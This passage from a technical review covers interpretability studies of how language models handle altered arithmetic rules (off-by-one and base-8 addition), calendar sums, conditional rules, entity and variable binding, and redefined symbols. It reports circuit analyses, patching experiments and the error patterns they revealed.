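Hu and colleagues scored the model's 1,024 heads jointly rather than one at a time. They gave each head a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusted the weights so that the weighted sum of the heads' average outputs would make the model add *k* on a prompt without examples. A penalty on the total weight pushed most weights to zero, leaving 33 heads with substantial weights. Adding the outputs of these heads gave 85% accuracy, compared with 31% for the 33 heads that Todd and colleagues' method ranked highest, so the choice of search method can greatly affect which heads appear important.

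Many of the 33 heads probably carry information about the format, for example that the answer should be a number. To find those that carry *k*, the researchers replaced heads' outputs with their averages across all values of *k*, which preserves the format but erases the offset. Three heads, one in layer 13 and two in layer 15, were enough for 79% accuracy when the other 30 supplied only these averages.

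Ye and colleagues found the function-induction heads of Llama-3 8B in layers 23 and 26. We would expect this later position if the model first has to work out a sum. The comparison with Hu and colleagues' results isn't exact, because they used the instruction-tuned version of the model and a different search method.

The three heads are also less essential to their task than Gemma-2's six are to off-by-one addition. On prompts with five examples, replacing the three heads' outputs with the general averages lowered accuracy from 87% to 43%, so other components must also carry information about *k*. In Qwen-2.5 7B, the best three heads were much less sufficient. Their outputs gave 29% accuracy on prompts without examples, compared with 91% when the model saw the examples.

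#### How the heads represent *k*

Each of the three Llama-3 heads produces a 128-dimensional output, but six directions in that space account for 97% of the variation between values of *k*. Restricting the heads to these directions lowered accuracy only from 79% to 76%.

Hu and colleagues found that the values along these directions rise and fall in waves as *k* increases, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 25 and 50. A wave with a period of 10 has the same value for 3, 13 and 23, so it can help identify the units digit but not the tens digit. Waves with periods of 25 and 50 change more slowly and help distinguish 3 from 13 or 23. When the researchers removed the directions with periods of 2, 5 and 10 from a head's output, the model mostly got the units digit wrong.

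Ye and colleagues note that such wave-like number codes complicate their analysis. These codes may also help explain why no single head in Gemma-2 produces a clean "+1". A head that carries only some of the waves would promote several digits and suppress others, and only the heads' combined output would give the correct answer. Nobody has yet shown that Gemma-2's function-induction heads work this way.

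#### How examples combine

Hu and colleagues also traced where the three heads get their information. The strongest signal came from each example's answer token and matched the difference between that example's answer and its input, even when the examples in one prompt used different values of *k*. The result supports part of Ye and colleagues' account by showing that, in a related task, a model can register an offset at an example's answer token, but it doesn't show that previous-token heads put the offset there.

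The signals from different examples tended to vary in opposite directions. Hu and colleagues interpret this as self-correction, in which later examples tend to compensate for an error in the signal from an earlier one. The evidence is a correlation, and the pattern was weaker or absent in two of the three Qwen heads. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* describes a similar process, in which the model roughly adds up small task signals from each example. When some examples are ambiguous, the model gives more weight to the clearer ones.

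### How much of the behaviour the circuit explains

A circuit is a set of components, together with the connections between them, that produces a particular behaviour. Ye and colleagues tested their circuit of 18 heads against three criteria that Wang and colleagues introduced for the name-completion circuit in GPT-2. They applied the criteria only to the "+1" part of the task, leaving out the heads that carry out ordinary addition.

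#### Faithfulness

A circuit is faithful if it produces the same behaviour on its own as the full model does. To test this, the researchers kept the 18 heads running on the altered prompt and knocked out the other heads. They then measured the logit difference F, which is positive when the model favours the usual answer:

| Run | F |
|---|---|
| Full model, standard prompt | 7.17 |
| Full model, altered prompt | −1.26 |
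| Circuit only, altered prompt | 0.56 |

The faithfulness score is the share of the full model's shift that the circuit reproduces:

(7.17 − 0.56) / (7.17 + 1.26) = 78.4%

The circuit's 18 heads account for most of the shift towards the altered answer but, on average, not enough of it to change the answer. F is still positive for the circuit alone, which favours the usual answer by about 1.75 to 1, whereas the full model favours the altered answer by about 3.5 to 1.

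Ye and colleagues then added every other head to the circuit, one at a time, to see which changed the score. Six heads improved it noticeably, and including all six raised it to 89%. That score corresponds to an F of about −0.3, a narrow preference for the altered answer. Adding a seventh, which looked like a function-induction head but worked against the rule, lowered the score to 82%. Two of the six helpful heads didn't fit any of the three groups, so the proposed sequence leaves out at least part of the mechanism.

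#### Completeness

A circuit is complete if it contains all the components that matter for the behaviour, including backups. Researchers test this by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, which should affect both equally if the circuit is complete. If the full model's performance drops less, it must have useful heads that the circuit lacks.

The full model usually performed slightly better than the circuit, which Ye and colleagues call only partially complete. Removing all the previous-token heads or all the function-induction heads made both the circuit and the full model favour the usual answer.

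#### Minimality

A circuit is minimal if it contains no unnecessary heads. Because backup heads can hide another head's effect, researchers test each head by first removing some of the others, then checking whether removing it makes a further difference. Every head in the circuit had an effect of more than 2% in this test. The researchers chose by hand which other heads to remove first, so the result shows that each head can matter under some conditions, but not how much it matters in normal use.

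#### The four-shot search

The path-patching search used only four examples per prompt to save computing time, and with four examples Gemma-2 got just 33% of the answers right. The logit difference can still reveal heads that move a wrong answer towards the right one, and the later ablation with sixteen examples confirmed that the six function-induction heads matter when the model usually succeeds. But a search on prompts that the model mostly gets wrong could miss heads that become important only with more examples. Repeating the search with sixteen examples would show whether such heads explain some of the missing behaviour.

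#### MLP layers

The circuit also contains only attention heads. When Ye and colleagues patched whole layers, they found that MLP layers played a critical role at some positions, but they left those layers for later work. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that the heads that carry the sum of two numbers in GPT-J, an older model, depend mainly on earlier MLP layers. In Gemma-2, MLP layers may similarly compute the ordinary sum, compare it with the answer in an example, or turn 6 into 7 once the heads have supplied "+1". The circuit shows how the altered rule reaches the final position but doesn't explain those calculations.

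#### Other kinds of rule

All the rules in these experiments were shifts or close to shifts, and moving one or two steps along a familiar sequence may be an unusually easy change to infer. Models get plenty of practice at it from counting and reciting the alphabet. *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) cites earlier work on "successor heads", which help models predict the next item in an ordered series, such as 3 after 2. Ye and colleagues don't claim that function induction works for every rule. The six heads also contribute to base-8 addition, where the model has to adjust some sums and leave others unchanged, but Gemma-2 is much less reliable on that task.

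## Arithmetic in other bases

Off-by-one addition adds one to every sum, but base-8 addition changes only some sums, so a model that corrects its base-10 answer must also work out when to correct it. Ye and colleagues tested base-8 addition on Gemma-2 9B, the model in which they had found the function-induction heads that contribute the "+1". The model's mistakes help show whether it computes in base 8 or corrects a base-10 sum.

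### Three kinds of sum

Two-digit sums fall into three cases, depending on whether the units digits add up to less than eight, to eight or nine, or to ten or more. Each units digit can be anything from 0 to 7, so there are 64 possible pairs.

| Sum | Units column | Base-10 answer | Base-8 answer | Digits that change | Pairs of units digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60+16 | 6 | 76 | 76 | None | 36 |
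| 25+16 | 11 | 41 | 43 | Units digit | 15 |
| 13+35 | 8 | 48 | 50 | Both | 13 |

Ye and colleagues propose an algorithm that a model might use to correct the base-10 answer:

1. Add the two numbers as if they were in base 10.
2. Add the two units digits. If the total is below 8, leave the answer alone.
3. If the total is 8 or 9, replace the answer's units digit (8 becomes 0 and 9 becomes 1) and add 1 to the digit on its left.
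4. If the total is 10 or more, add 2 to the units digit only.

Steps 3 and 4 differ only because they act on separate digits. Both add 2 to the number as a whole, as in 48+2=50 and 41+2=43. The correction for a units carry is 1 in base 9, 3 in base 7 and 4 in base 6.

The researchers used only sums that have two digits in both bases, so none of them carried out of the left column. In base 8, a carry out of that column adds another 20 to the correction. For example, 75+7 is 82 in base 10 and 104 in base 8.

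### The "add 22" shortcut

GPT-4 came up with a cruder correction in *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer* (Ye, Axmed and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study with the same lead researcher. The study used GPT-4 to write and revise prompts for an older model, text-davinci-003. GPT-4 was given solved base-8 sums but wasn't told they were in base 8. It started with an instruction to add the two numbers, which scored 0%. After three rounds of revision, its prompt included a rule to add the numbers, then add 2 if both were below 50, or 22 if either was 50 or more.

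The rule works for 75+7, where it turns the base-10 sum, 82, into the correct answer, 104. It fails for 52+17, where only the units column carries. The base-10 sum is 69 and the correct answer is 71, but the rule gives 91. It also fails for 60+16, where the base-10 sum, 76, is already correct but the rule changes it to 98.

GPT-4 had found the right amounts but applied them under the wrong condition. A number of 50 or more makes a carry in the left column likely but doesn't guarantee one, and the rule doesn't take the units column into account. The rule would give the right answer for 39% of all pairs of two-digit base-8 numbers if it were applied without mistakes, or 52% excluding sums that need no change.

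Even so, text-davinci-003 averaged 37% with shortcuts of this kind, compared with 17% when the prompt told it to add in base 8 and 28% after GPT-4 had improved that prompt. The model was therefore more accurate with a faulty correction of a base-10 sum than with a correct description of the task. But GPT-4 wrote the rule out in words for another model to follow, so the result doesn't show what happens inside a model that learns base 8 from examples.

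GPT-4 also sometimes called the supplied base-9 answers wrong, despite instructions that they were correct. When the researchers hinted that the sums might use a different base, it once suggested base 80.

### Gemma-2's mistakes

Ye and colleagues prompted Gemma-2 with 32 solved base-8 sums followed by a new sum, again without naming the base. They ran 100 prompts for each kind of sum and recorded which digits of the model's answer differed from the base-10 answer.

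| Kind of sum | Correct change | No change made | Units digit only | Left digit only | Both digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like 60+16 | None | 93 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Like 25+16 | Units digit only | 83 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Like 13+35 | Both digits | 68 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

Gemma-2 made needless changes in 7% of the sums without a carry. It left out the required change in 83% of sums like 25+16, and left it out or made only half of it in 84% of sums like 13+35. (The published counts for sums like 25+16 add up to 97, not 100.)

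Most of this would not be visible from accuracy alone. If every pair of units digits were equally common, Gemma-2 would score about 59%, close to the 56% that a model would score by always answering in base 10.

Gemma-2 gave 170 wrong answers to sums whose base-8 and base-10 answers differ, and 151 of them were exactly the base-10 sum. In 84 answers to sums like 13+35, the last digit was 8 or 9, which don't exist in base 8 and so appear nowhere in the examples. Adding column by column in base 8 wouldn't produce those digits. Converting both numbers to base 10 and the result back to base 8 wouldn't produce 48 either, because eleven plus twenty-nine is forty, which is written 50 in base 8.

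Gemma-2 might instead switch between two complete procedures, adding in base 10 on most prompts and in base 8 on a few. The half-finished corrections are evidence against this. In 16 cases, the model raised the left digit but kept the 8 or 9, which for 13+35 would give 58. Neither procedure, done correctly, produces that answer, and neither would change 76.

The researchers then replaced the outputs of the six function-induction heads with the outputs from matching base-10 prompts, and Gemma-2 gave the base-10 sum on all 300 prompts. It stopped making both correct and needless adjustments, and losing the needless ones raised its accuracy on sums without a carry from 93% to 100%. The adjustments therefore depend on these heads, but the base-10 sum does not. In bases 6, 7 and 9, the same replacement also lowered accuracy wherever Gemma-2 could do the task beforehand.

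As in off-by-one addition, the replacement outputs might push the model towards the ordinary answer. Checking this for base 8 would require a separate test with the heads set to zero. Correction is still the better explanation of what Gemma-2 does on these prompts. The model might behave differently if the prompt contained the words "base 8", which could lead it to use what it has learned about that system.

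### Base-10 addition in other number systems

Studies of ordinary arithmetic make it more plausible that a model would start from a base-10 sum. Earlier work described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", in which many MLP neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result in a certain range or with a certain remainder, and their combined output produces the answer. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether these neurons depend on notation by giving three Llama-3 models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems.

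A core set of neurons took part in all three formats. When Llama-3 8B solved an addition or subtraction problem in one format but failed the same problem written in symbols, copying the core neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one fixed more than 97% of the errors. But the neurons' roles varied between formats, and on average only 31% of the shared neurons fell into exactly the same categories in every format. All the problems were in base 10, so the study shows that a model reuses its base-10 mechanisms when the notation changes, but it doesn't test whether the model also reuses them when the base changes.

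Calendar arithmetic comes closer to a change of base, because months start again after 12, weekdays after 7 and hours after 24. In Goodfire's account, Llama-3.1 8B finds the month six months after August by first computing 6+8=14, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the detailed evidence. The model represents months as points on a circle, so it could in principle find the answer by moving six steps around the circle instead.

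The researchers patched the model's internal values between calendar questions and ordinary sums. Values from "6+8=" made the model answer a question about months with "February". Values from "six months after August" made it complete an unrelated sum with 14, or sometimes 114. Patches from month questions produced either the predicted sum or a number exactly 100 higher in over 60% of cases, and never produced the name of a month.

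The model also uses the same components for both kinds of question. In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, do most of the layer's addition for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Removing them lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Their activity repeats with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than 7 or 12.

Llama's errors on month questions come mainly after the addition. It answered every question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% when the sum was greater than 12. In 63% of the cases where it gave the wrong month, patching still revealed the correct sum. For example, it gave the wrong month for twenty months after October, where the correct sum is 10 + 20 = 30. Subtracting 12 only when the sum exceeds 12 is a conditional correction, much like adding 2 only when the units column carries. Llama did worse when the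 researchers asked directly for sums "mod 12" (the remainder after dividing by 12) than when they asked about months.

Gemma-2 often leaves out the second step in base-8 addition, perhaps partly because the format of the question doesn't force it. 48 looks like a good answer to 13+35, whereas a model can't stop at 14 when the answer must be a month.

These findings count against the idea that models have a separate addition procedure for every number system. They don't show whether a model adding in base 8 converts the numbers to their true values first, or adds them as if they were in base 10 and then corrects the sum. Llama turns August into its true number before adding, whereas a model that corrects a base-8 sum starts by reading 13 as thirteen, although it stands for eleven. Only the base-8 mistakes are evidence about which method is used, and they come from another model.

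### Inferring when to make a correction

Gemma-2 has difficulty because the correction applies to only some sums. The size of the correction isn't the problem, since the model can learn off-by-two addition from examples.

In off-by-one addition, the gap between the expected and the given answer is +1 in every example, so a mechanism that combines the gaps still gets +1. In base 8, the gap is 0 in some examples and 2 in others. If all pairs of units digits are equally common, the average gap is about 0.9, which is never the right correction. The model has to separate the two groups of examples, work out what distinguishes them and check the new sum for that feature.

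The feature is hard to spot because it depends on the total of two digits from different numbers. Other features, such as large digits or a large sum, partly match it, and GPT-4's cut-off at 50 shows how easily a solver can use one of those instead. Gemma-2 also writes the left digit first, so for 13+35 it must raise the 4 to 5 before it writes the units digit.

Ye and colleagues suggest that base-8 addition may take three steps (add, test for a carry, adjust) and that Gemma-2 may be able to infer only one extra step from examples. The model did learn something about the carry condition, since it changed at least one digit in 32% of sums like 13+35 but in only 7% of sums without a carry. It may have used the 8 or 9 in the base-10 answer as a cue, since base 8 has neither digit.

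#### Conditions stated in the prompt

Models do much better when the prompt states the condition. *Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, August 2026) studied the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". Each prompt stated the rule, gave eight worked examples and ended with a new number. Gemma-3 4B, Gemma-3 12B and Qwen3-8B followed the rule at least 92% of the time in each of six languages.

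The researchers wanted to know if the models first compute whether the condition holds and only then select a word. They started with a prompt that had the usual rule and a number above 5, so the answer was "dog". One layer at a time, they then replaced the residual stream at the last token with the one from one of three other prompts. Two of these prompts had the opposite rule, so the answer for numbers above 5 was "cat".

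| Prompt that supplies the values | Is its number above 5? | Its own answer | Result if the layer holds the condition | Result if the layer holds the answer word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rule | No | cat | cat | cat |
| Swapped rule | Yes | cat | dog | cat |
| Swapped rule | No | dog | cat | dog |

The two swapped-rule prompts distinguish between the possibilities. In the English version with Gemma-3 4B, the effect of patching layers 20 to 22 followed the condition almost every time, but from layer 23 on it followed the answer word. Using a standard they had set in advance, the researchers found a middle layer that carried the condition in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and language. In Gemma-3 4B, they also found such layers for other conditions, including whether a letter is a vowel.

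A layer that held only the number would give the same results in this table, because later layers could still compare it with 5. Thavarasa and Sukumar give two arguments against this explanation. Patching the number at its own position in the text no longer had any effect by layer 20, and changing a single residual-stream direction, trained to represent true or false, reproduced 67% of the shift. They acknowledge that patching between rules with different thresholds would settle which explanation is right, since a number like 6 is greater than 5 but not greater than 7.

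They found no general mechanism for the second half of the rule, choosing the word. In each model, they trained a small set of directions that switched the answer between "dog" and "cat" on every new prompt they tried. The same directions almost never switched "fox" and "owl". In Gemma-3 4B, the directions also worked when the rule was in Tamil or Chinese and the answers were still the English words "dog" and "cat", so they seem tied to those words.

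This result doesn't carry over directly to base 8. Choosing between two words is easier than adjusting a sum, and no learned rule favours "dog" for large numbers. The prompts also both stated and demonstrated the condition, so the result doesn't show that a model can infer one from examples alone. A useful experiment would be to tell Gemma-2 to add 2 whenever the units digits total eight or more. If it still gave mostly base-10 answers, that would suggest it has trouble applying the condition, not just inferring it.

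### What written-out steps change

Gemma-2 had to answer immediately after the "=". A model that writes out its working can handle each carry separately, and it can test for a carry by comparing against a number already in the text.

Worked examples differ in how they handle a column. In *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024), the base-9 examples add each pair of digits in base 10 first. For 47+58:

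1. 7+8 is 15 in base 10, which is one nine and six. Write 6 and carry 1.
2. 4+5+1 is 10 in base 10, which is one nine and one. Write 1 and carry 1.
3. The answer is 116.

The base-16 examples in *Large Language Models can Learn Rules* (2023) add digits directly rather than going through base 10, as in C+D=19, where C is twelve and D is thirteen. Wu and colleagues do the same in base 11, with 5+8=12. Adding directly takes fewer steps but requires an addition table that models have rarely practised. Going through base 10 needs only familiar sums and a subtraction.

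Reasoning models have to choose their own method. Nguyen and colleagues print responses to 66+50 in base 7 from the small reasoning models they tested. One contains the phrase "sum of 116 in base 7", which is the base-10 sum labeled as base 7. Another passage brings up converting both numbers to base 10 and back, then raises the question of whether they could be added directly. A correct solution adds column by column, converting 6+5 from 11 in base 10 to 14 in base 7, and reaches 146.

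This last method is recomputation, because the model never writes 116 and then adjusts it. But it still uses base-10 addition for each column. A model that writes out the steps therefore doesn't need a base-7 adding mechanism, because each column's sum is small enough to convert easily.

They also make success depend on which method the model starts with. A model that writes 116 before considering the base has already made the mistake, which it might have avoided by comparing methods first. This could explain why the smallest model Liu and colleagues tested usually failed three-digit base-7 additions at the first attempt but nearly always solved them within 32 attempts, and why forcing the reasoning to begin with "Okay" helped Nguyen and colleagues' models. Sorting the failed attempts into base-10 sums and slips in base-7 working would test this explanation.

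## How a redefined symbol is tied to its new value inside the model

Redefining a symbol, as in "let π be 462", changes only what that symbol stands for, while changing the number base affects a whole procedure. To follow the redefinition, a model has to store the link between π and 462, which researchers call a binding. It then has to retrieve that link when π comes up again and calculate with 462 instead of the 3.14 it learned in training.

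A failure at any of these three steps can produce the same wrong answer. If the prompt continues "π times 2 is" and the model outputs 6.28, it may never have stored the link, may have failed to find it, or may have found 462 and still used 3.14. Patching can distinguish the three cases. In the table, a "state" is the residual stream at one position in the text.

| Step | Experiment | Result if the step works |
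|---|---|---|
| Store | Copy the state at the number from "let π be 731" into "let π be 462" | The answer changes from 924 to 1,462 |
| Find | Give π and a second symbol different values, then exchange whatever marks the links and leave the numbers alone | A question about π gets the other symbol's value |
| Use | Copy the state at the second π into an unrelated prompt that only asks for a number to be repeated | The model writes 462 there and 924 in the original prompt |

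If the model writes 462 in the unrelated prompt but 6.28 in the original, it found the new value but didn't use it. Researchers have run versions of the first two experiments many times, mostly with names and objects instead of redefined constants.

### Binding identifiers

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studies prompts that say Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, without naming either city. When asked where Bob lives, the model should answer Bangkok. Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model gives each pair an internal tag, called a binding ID, so that Alice and France share one tag and Bob and Thailand share another. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches his.

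On this account, the state at a country's name is a sum of two vectors, one for the country and one for the tag:

state(country *a*, pair *k*) = f(a) + b(k)

The states at people's names have the same form, with their own vectors. If this is right, an experimenter should be able to replace the country and keep the tag. Feng and Steinhardt ran LLaMA 30B on a second prompt with different people and countries, and copied the state at its first country into the original prompt. They froze the states at the other positions so that the change could not spread. The model then treated Alice as living in the new country and still answered correctly about Bob. This corresponds to the storage test for π. For a number that takes up several tokens, an experimenter would have to copy the states at all of them. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced biographies instead of countries, copying only the state at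 the first token didn't work.

The more direct test swaps the tags and leaves the countries in place. The tags can't be read directly, so the researchers estimated the difference between them by averaging the states at the second country over 500 prompts and subtracting the average for the first. Because the countries varied at random, their effects cancelled out and left b(1) − b(0). Adding this vector to the first country's state and subtracting it from the second's should make the model swap the countries it assigns to the two people. Swapping the people's tags instead should have the same effect, and swapping both the people's tags and the countries' tags should leave the original pairs intact.

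| Tags exchanged on | Original answer for the first person (%) | Original answer for the second person (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 99 | 100 |
| Countries | 0 | 3 |
| People | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 97 | 99 |

Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. These percentages include a correction for the model's tendency to favour whichever country comes later, regardless of whose home it is.

The altered links also held through further reasoning. In a harder version with LLaMA 65B, the prompt also states which colour the person living in each city likes, such as tan for Paris, then asks which colour Elizabeth likes. The model has to go from Elizabeth to France, from France to Paris and from Paris to tan. It was right 73% to 79% of the time, and exchanging one set of tags reduced this to between 24% and 28%. A redefined constant's link to its new value must also hold through further reasoning,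 since a model usually has to use the value after finding it.

The tags can carry over from one kind of sentence to another. In a task with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt erased the tags and added back differences measured on other tasks. Tags from a task about favourite foods gave 80% accuracy and tags from one about coloured shapes gave 71%, compared with 88% for the countries task's own tags and about 30% for random vectors. The interventions also worked better in larger models.

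The researchers found an exception in a fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model that had to match answer labels to "Positive" and "Negative". It stored the label directly in the state at the option's text, with no separate tag. A model could likewise bind π by storing "the value of π" in the state at 462. Copying the state at 731 from a prompt that defines another symbol would then bring the wrong symbol along with the number, so the storage test would give a different result.

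### Retrieval by position, word and pointer

The tags in effect number the pairs. This is compatible with another of Feng and Steinhardt's results, in which moving the people's or countries' apparent positions past each other barely changed the answers. The states they moved already had their tags, so the test rules out only a model that relies on a word's position in the text, not one that relies on a pair's number, such as "the second pair".

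Most of these experiments involved two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 and found that the pair's place in the list was no longer enough. They distinguish three ways for a model to find an answer:

- by position, from the pair's place in the list;
- by associated word (they call this lexical), from the word in the question that belongs to the same pair;
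- by direct pointer (they call this reflexive), from a reference to the answer's own token.

Normally all three lead to the same answer. To separate them, the researchers copied the model's state at the last token of one prompt into another prompt with the same words in different pairs. They took the state from the prompt "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Ann loves. They copied it into the prompt "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Tim loves.

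| What the copied state holds | Answer in the first prompt |
|---|---|
| "The second pair" | jam |
| "The pair with Ann" | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| Nothing relevant | tea |

The researchers ran this kind of test on nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In Gemma-2 2B, position almost completely determined the answer when it indicated an item at the start or end of a 20-item list. In the middle of the list, position accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the other answers were items close to the one it indicated. The model relied more on the associated word or the pointer in these cases.

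Word order affects which of these two the model can use. In "Tim loves tea", attention heads can look back only at earlier words, so the state at "tea" can include information about Tim, but the state at "Tim" can't include information about tea. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model needs another way to retrieve "Tim", and Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose the pointer. To distinguish a copied pointer from a copied answer, they repeated the test with an answer, "cod", that appeared only in the prompt they copied from. When they patched the usual layer, the model did not answer "cod", as expected if the state held a pointer to a word that wasn't there. One layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer, the same patch did make it answer "cod".

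They then fitted a formula that adds up the three signals, with the positional one spread over neighbouring items. Its predictions scored about 0.95 for similarity to the model's, where 1 means identical probabilities. A formula that put all the probability on the item at the indicated position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all items as equally likely. This comparison understates how useful position is, because a positional signal that spreads over neighbours scored between 0.69 and 0.84 by itself, depending on which word in the group the question asked for.

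A prompt with a single redefinition can't show which route a model takes, because all three lead to 462. A contract with twenty definitions could, and the results suggest that a model would be most likely to confuse a term in the middle of the list with its neighbours, an error unrelated to the term's usual meaning. The wording of the redefinition may also matter. "Let π be 462" puts the symbol before the value, so the model's state at 462 can include π, whereas "let 462 be the value of π" would make the model rely more on a pointer. Nobody seems to have compared the two wordings for redefined constants, though the experiment would be easy to run.

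### Variables in short programs

A symbol's value may be another symbol. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small 12-layer transformer on 17-line programs that contain lines such as `b=8`, `q=b` and `z=q`. The last line names the variable whose value the model must give. If that variable is z, the model has to follow the chain back to 8 and ignore unrelated chains. After training, it answered correctly more than 99.9% of the time.

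The researchers traced the value by changing the 8 to another number and copying states or head outputs from the changed program into the original. The number moved along the chain one link at a time. Certain heads in layers 6 and 7 carried it to the right-hand side of `q=b`, heads in layers 7 to 9 carried it further, and heads in layer 11 carried it to the end. One head handled two different links, which suggests that the model uses a similar code at each step.

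The researchers found that the states represented numbers and variable names separately, with ten directions that predicted the number and 26 that predicted the variable's name. Exchanging only the number directions between two programs changed the answer as expected 92% of the time, and exchanging only the name directions did so 87% of the time. A model that stored the name π and the value 462 in separate directions like these could change the value without changing the name.

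The model also kept an earlier, cruder method. Partway through training, it mostly answered with the number on the first or second line, which was enough for 56% accuracy. It later learned to follow chains but still used the shortcut when the answer was on one of those lines. In those programs, the first layers moved the number straight to the end of the text, and patching that route changed the answer more than 80% of the time. Wu, Geiger and Millière therefore describe the general method as overriding the shortcut only when necessary. The shortcut is a habit about where answers appear, which is different from knowing that π is 3.14, but it shows that a model can learn a better method without losing a worse one.

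### Symbols with a new meaning in every prompt

Those letters still referred to ordinary digits. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) used letters with no fixed meaning. They trained four-layer transformers on equations from small groups. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into a third according to certain laws, such as the hours on a clock under addition. Each sequence assigned letters to the elements at random, so "kc=f" might stand for 2+3=5 in one sequence and something unrelated in the next. The model could learn what a letter meant only from the other equations in the sequence.

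It still became almost perfect with enough equations, even on groups it had not seen in training and on questions whose answer it couldn't copy. Todd and colleagues identified three methods:

- Copying. If "kc=f" appears earlier, one head attends to its answer and raises the score of f. Patching in that head's output raised the probability of the right answer by 0.91 on average, while no other head managed more than 0.08. The same head can copy from the reversed equation, "ck=f".
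- Recognising the identity, the element that changes nothing, like 0 in addition. One head raises the scores of both letters in the question, and another lowers the score of the letter that earlier equations reveal as the identity. The other letter remains.
- Elimination. The model raises the scores of all letters that belong to the same group, then lowers those that other equations rule out. In a group, if "kb=g" is true, no other letter combined with k in that order can give g.

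None of these methods requires working out which number a letter stands for, whereas the number codes that Hu and colleagues found in Llama-3 represent an offset as waves with different periods. The algebra results therefore show that a transformer can work with a symbol purely through its relations to other symbols. Those relations aren't enough for a redefined π, because computing "462 times 2" requires the number.

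The evidence for elimination is also less direct than the evidence for copying. The researchers trained a 16-dimensional set of directions so that exchanging them between sequences would produce the expected answer, and this worked 99.8% of the time. But trained directions can succeed without being a general part of the model's method. Thavarasa and Sukumar trained one set on two pairs of answer words at once, and it switched both pairs perfectly but switched a third pair at most 1% of the time.

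When Todd and colleagues added a false "kc=j" to a sequence that already contained "kc=f", the copying head attended to both answers and raised the scores of both. Both values in that experiment came from the prompt, whereas one of the two values for a redefined π comes from training.

### Symbols that already mean something

The binding experiments above use symbols such as Alice and z, which have no usual country or value. A model that binds these correctly might still fail when a prompt redefines π, NAND or "metre", because it also has to override a value learned in training. None of the experiments tests this. The example with France and Paris draws on learned facts, but the prompt never contradicts them.

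With some redefinitions, binding may have no opportunity to affect the answer. In Stringli and colleagues' question about the Earth's surface area, for example, π does not appear again after it is redefined, so a model that recalls the finished figure instead of the formula has no symbol to look up.

The closest study, *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026), redefines ordinary words. In its main example, a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and the model has to name a word related to "doctor". The altered answer, which follows the glossary, is "forest", and the default answer is "hospital". A control prompt instead defines a word with no strong link to either answer, such as "class", as "forest" and asks the same question about it. The interference score is how much the lead of "forest" over "hospital" shrinks when the defined word is "doctor" rather than the control word.

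In Gemma-2 2B, the lead of "forest" over "hospital", measured in natural logarithms, was 8.0 with "doctor" and 16.8 with "class". Even with "doctor", the model preferred "forest" by about 3,000 to 1, so counting correct answers would not reveal any interference. Across 11 models with up to 9 billion parameters, average interference ranged from 1.3 to 2.7, which divides the odds in favour of the new meaning by between 4 and 15. Interference was smaller in larger models and in models tuned to follow instructions.

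Wang also measured how strongly each model preferred the default answer without any redefinition. If a definition only added a fixed amount to the altered answer's score, each extra unit of prior preference should cause close to one more unit of interference. The measured increase was about 0.1 units overall and between 0.15 and 0.2 for three of the four kinds of redefinition. For redefinitions to an opposite, such as "small means big", it was indistinguishable from zero. A definition therefore seems to weaken the old association as well as compete with it. These figures may understate the prior's influence, because a model's preference for "hospital" comes partly from how common the word is, which also affects the control prompt.

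The patching experiment covered only words redefined as their opposites, in five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Wang copied states from the control prompt into the conflicting prompt at three positions: the defined word, its new meaning in the definition, and the word in the question. Copying all three restored 92% to 106% of the lost lead. The best pair of positions, always the defined word and the word in the question, restored 59% to 89%.

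This evidence is weaker than it looks, because two of those positions hold different words in the two prompts. Copying their states in an early layer is almost the same as typing the control word instead, and the chosen layer was layer 2 or 3 in three of the five models. The third position is more informative because it holds the same word in both prompts. When Wang replaced its state with one from a different test item, the lead recovered less in every case. The default answer's score still fell, but the altered answer's score fell much more than with the matching state, so suppressing the old meaning is not enough if the model loses the new one.

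The test also doesn't cover the last of the three steps, because the altered answer is already in the definition. The model has to store and find that answer but doesn't have to calculate anything with it.

Misleading names in code create a similar conflict. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 short Python functions and changed either the code or a name or comment in it so that the words and the code disagreed. For example, a comment might mention odd numbers when the code selects even ones. Four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters often predicted the output that the words suggested. Patching showed the relevant information first at the changed word or code, then at a few positions in between, and finally at the end of the prompt. The researchers kept only examples that misled at least one model, so the error rates don't show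 how common the problem is. The patches show where the conflict affects the answer, but not whether the overridden meaning is still active.

These studies come close to the case of π, but neither redefines a constant, an operator or a unit, so we can still only predict what happens to 3.14 after "let π be 462".

### Overwriting or coexistence

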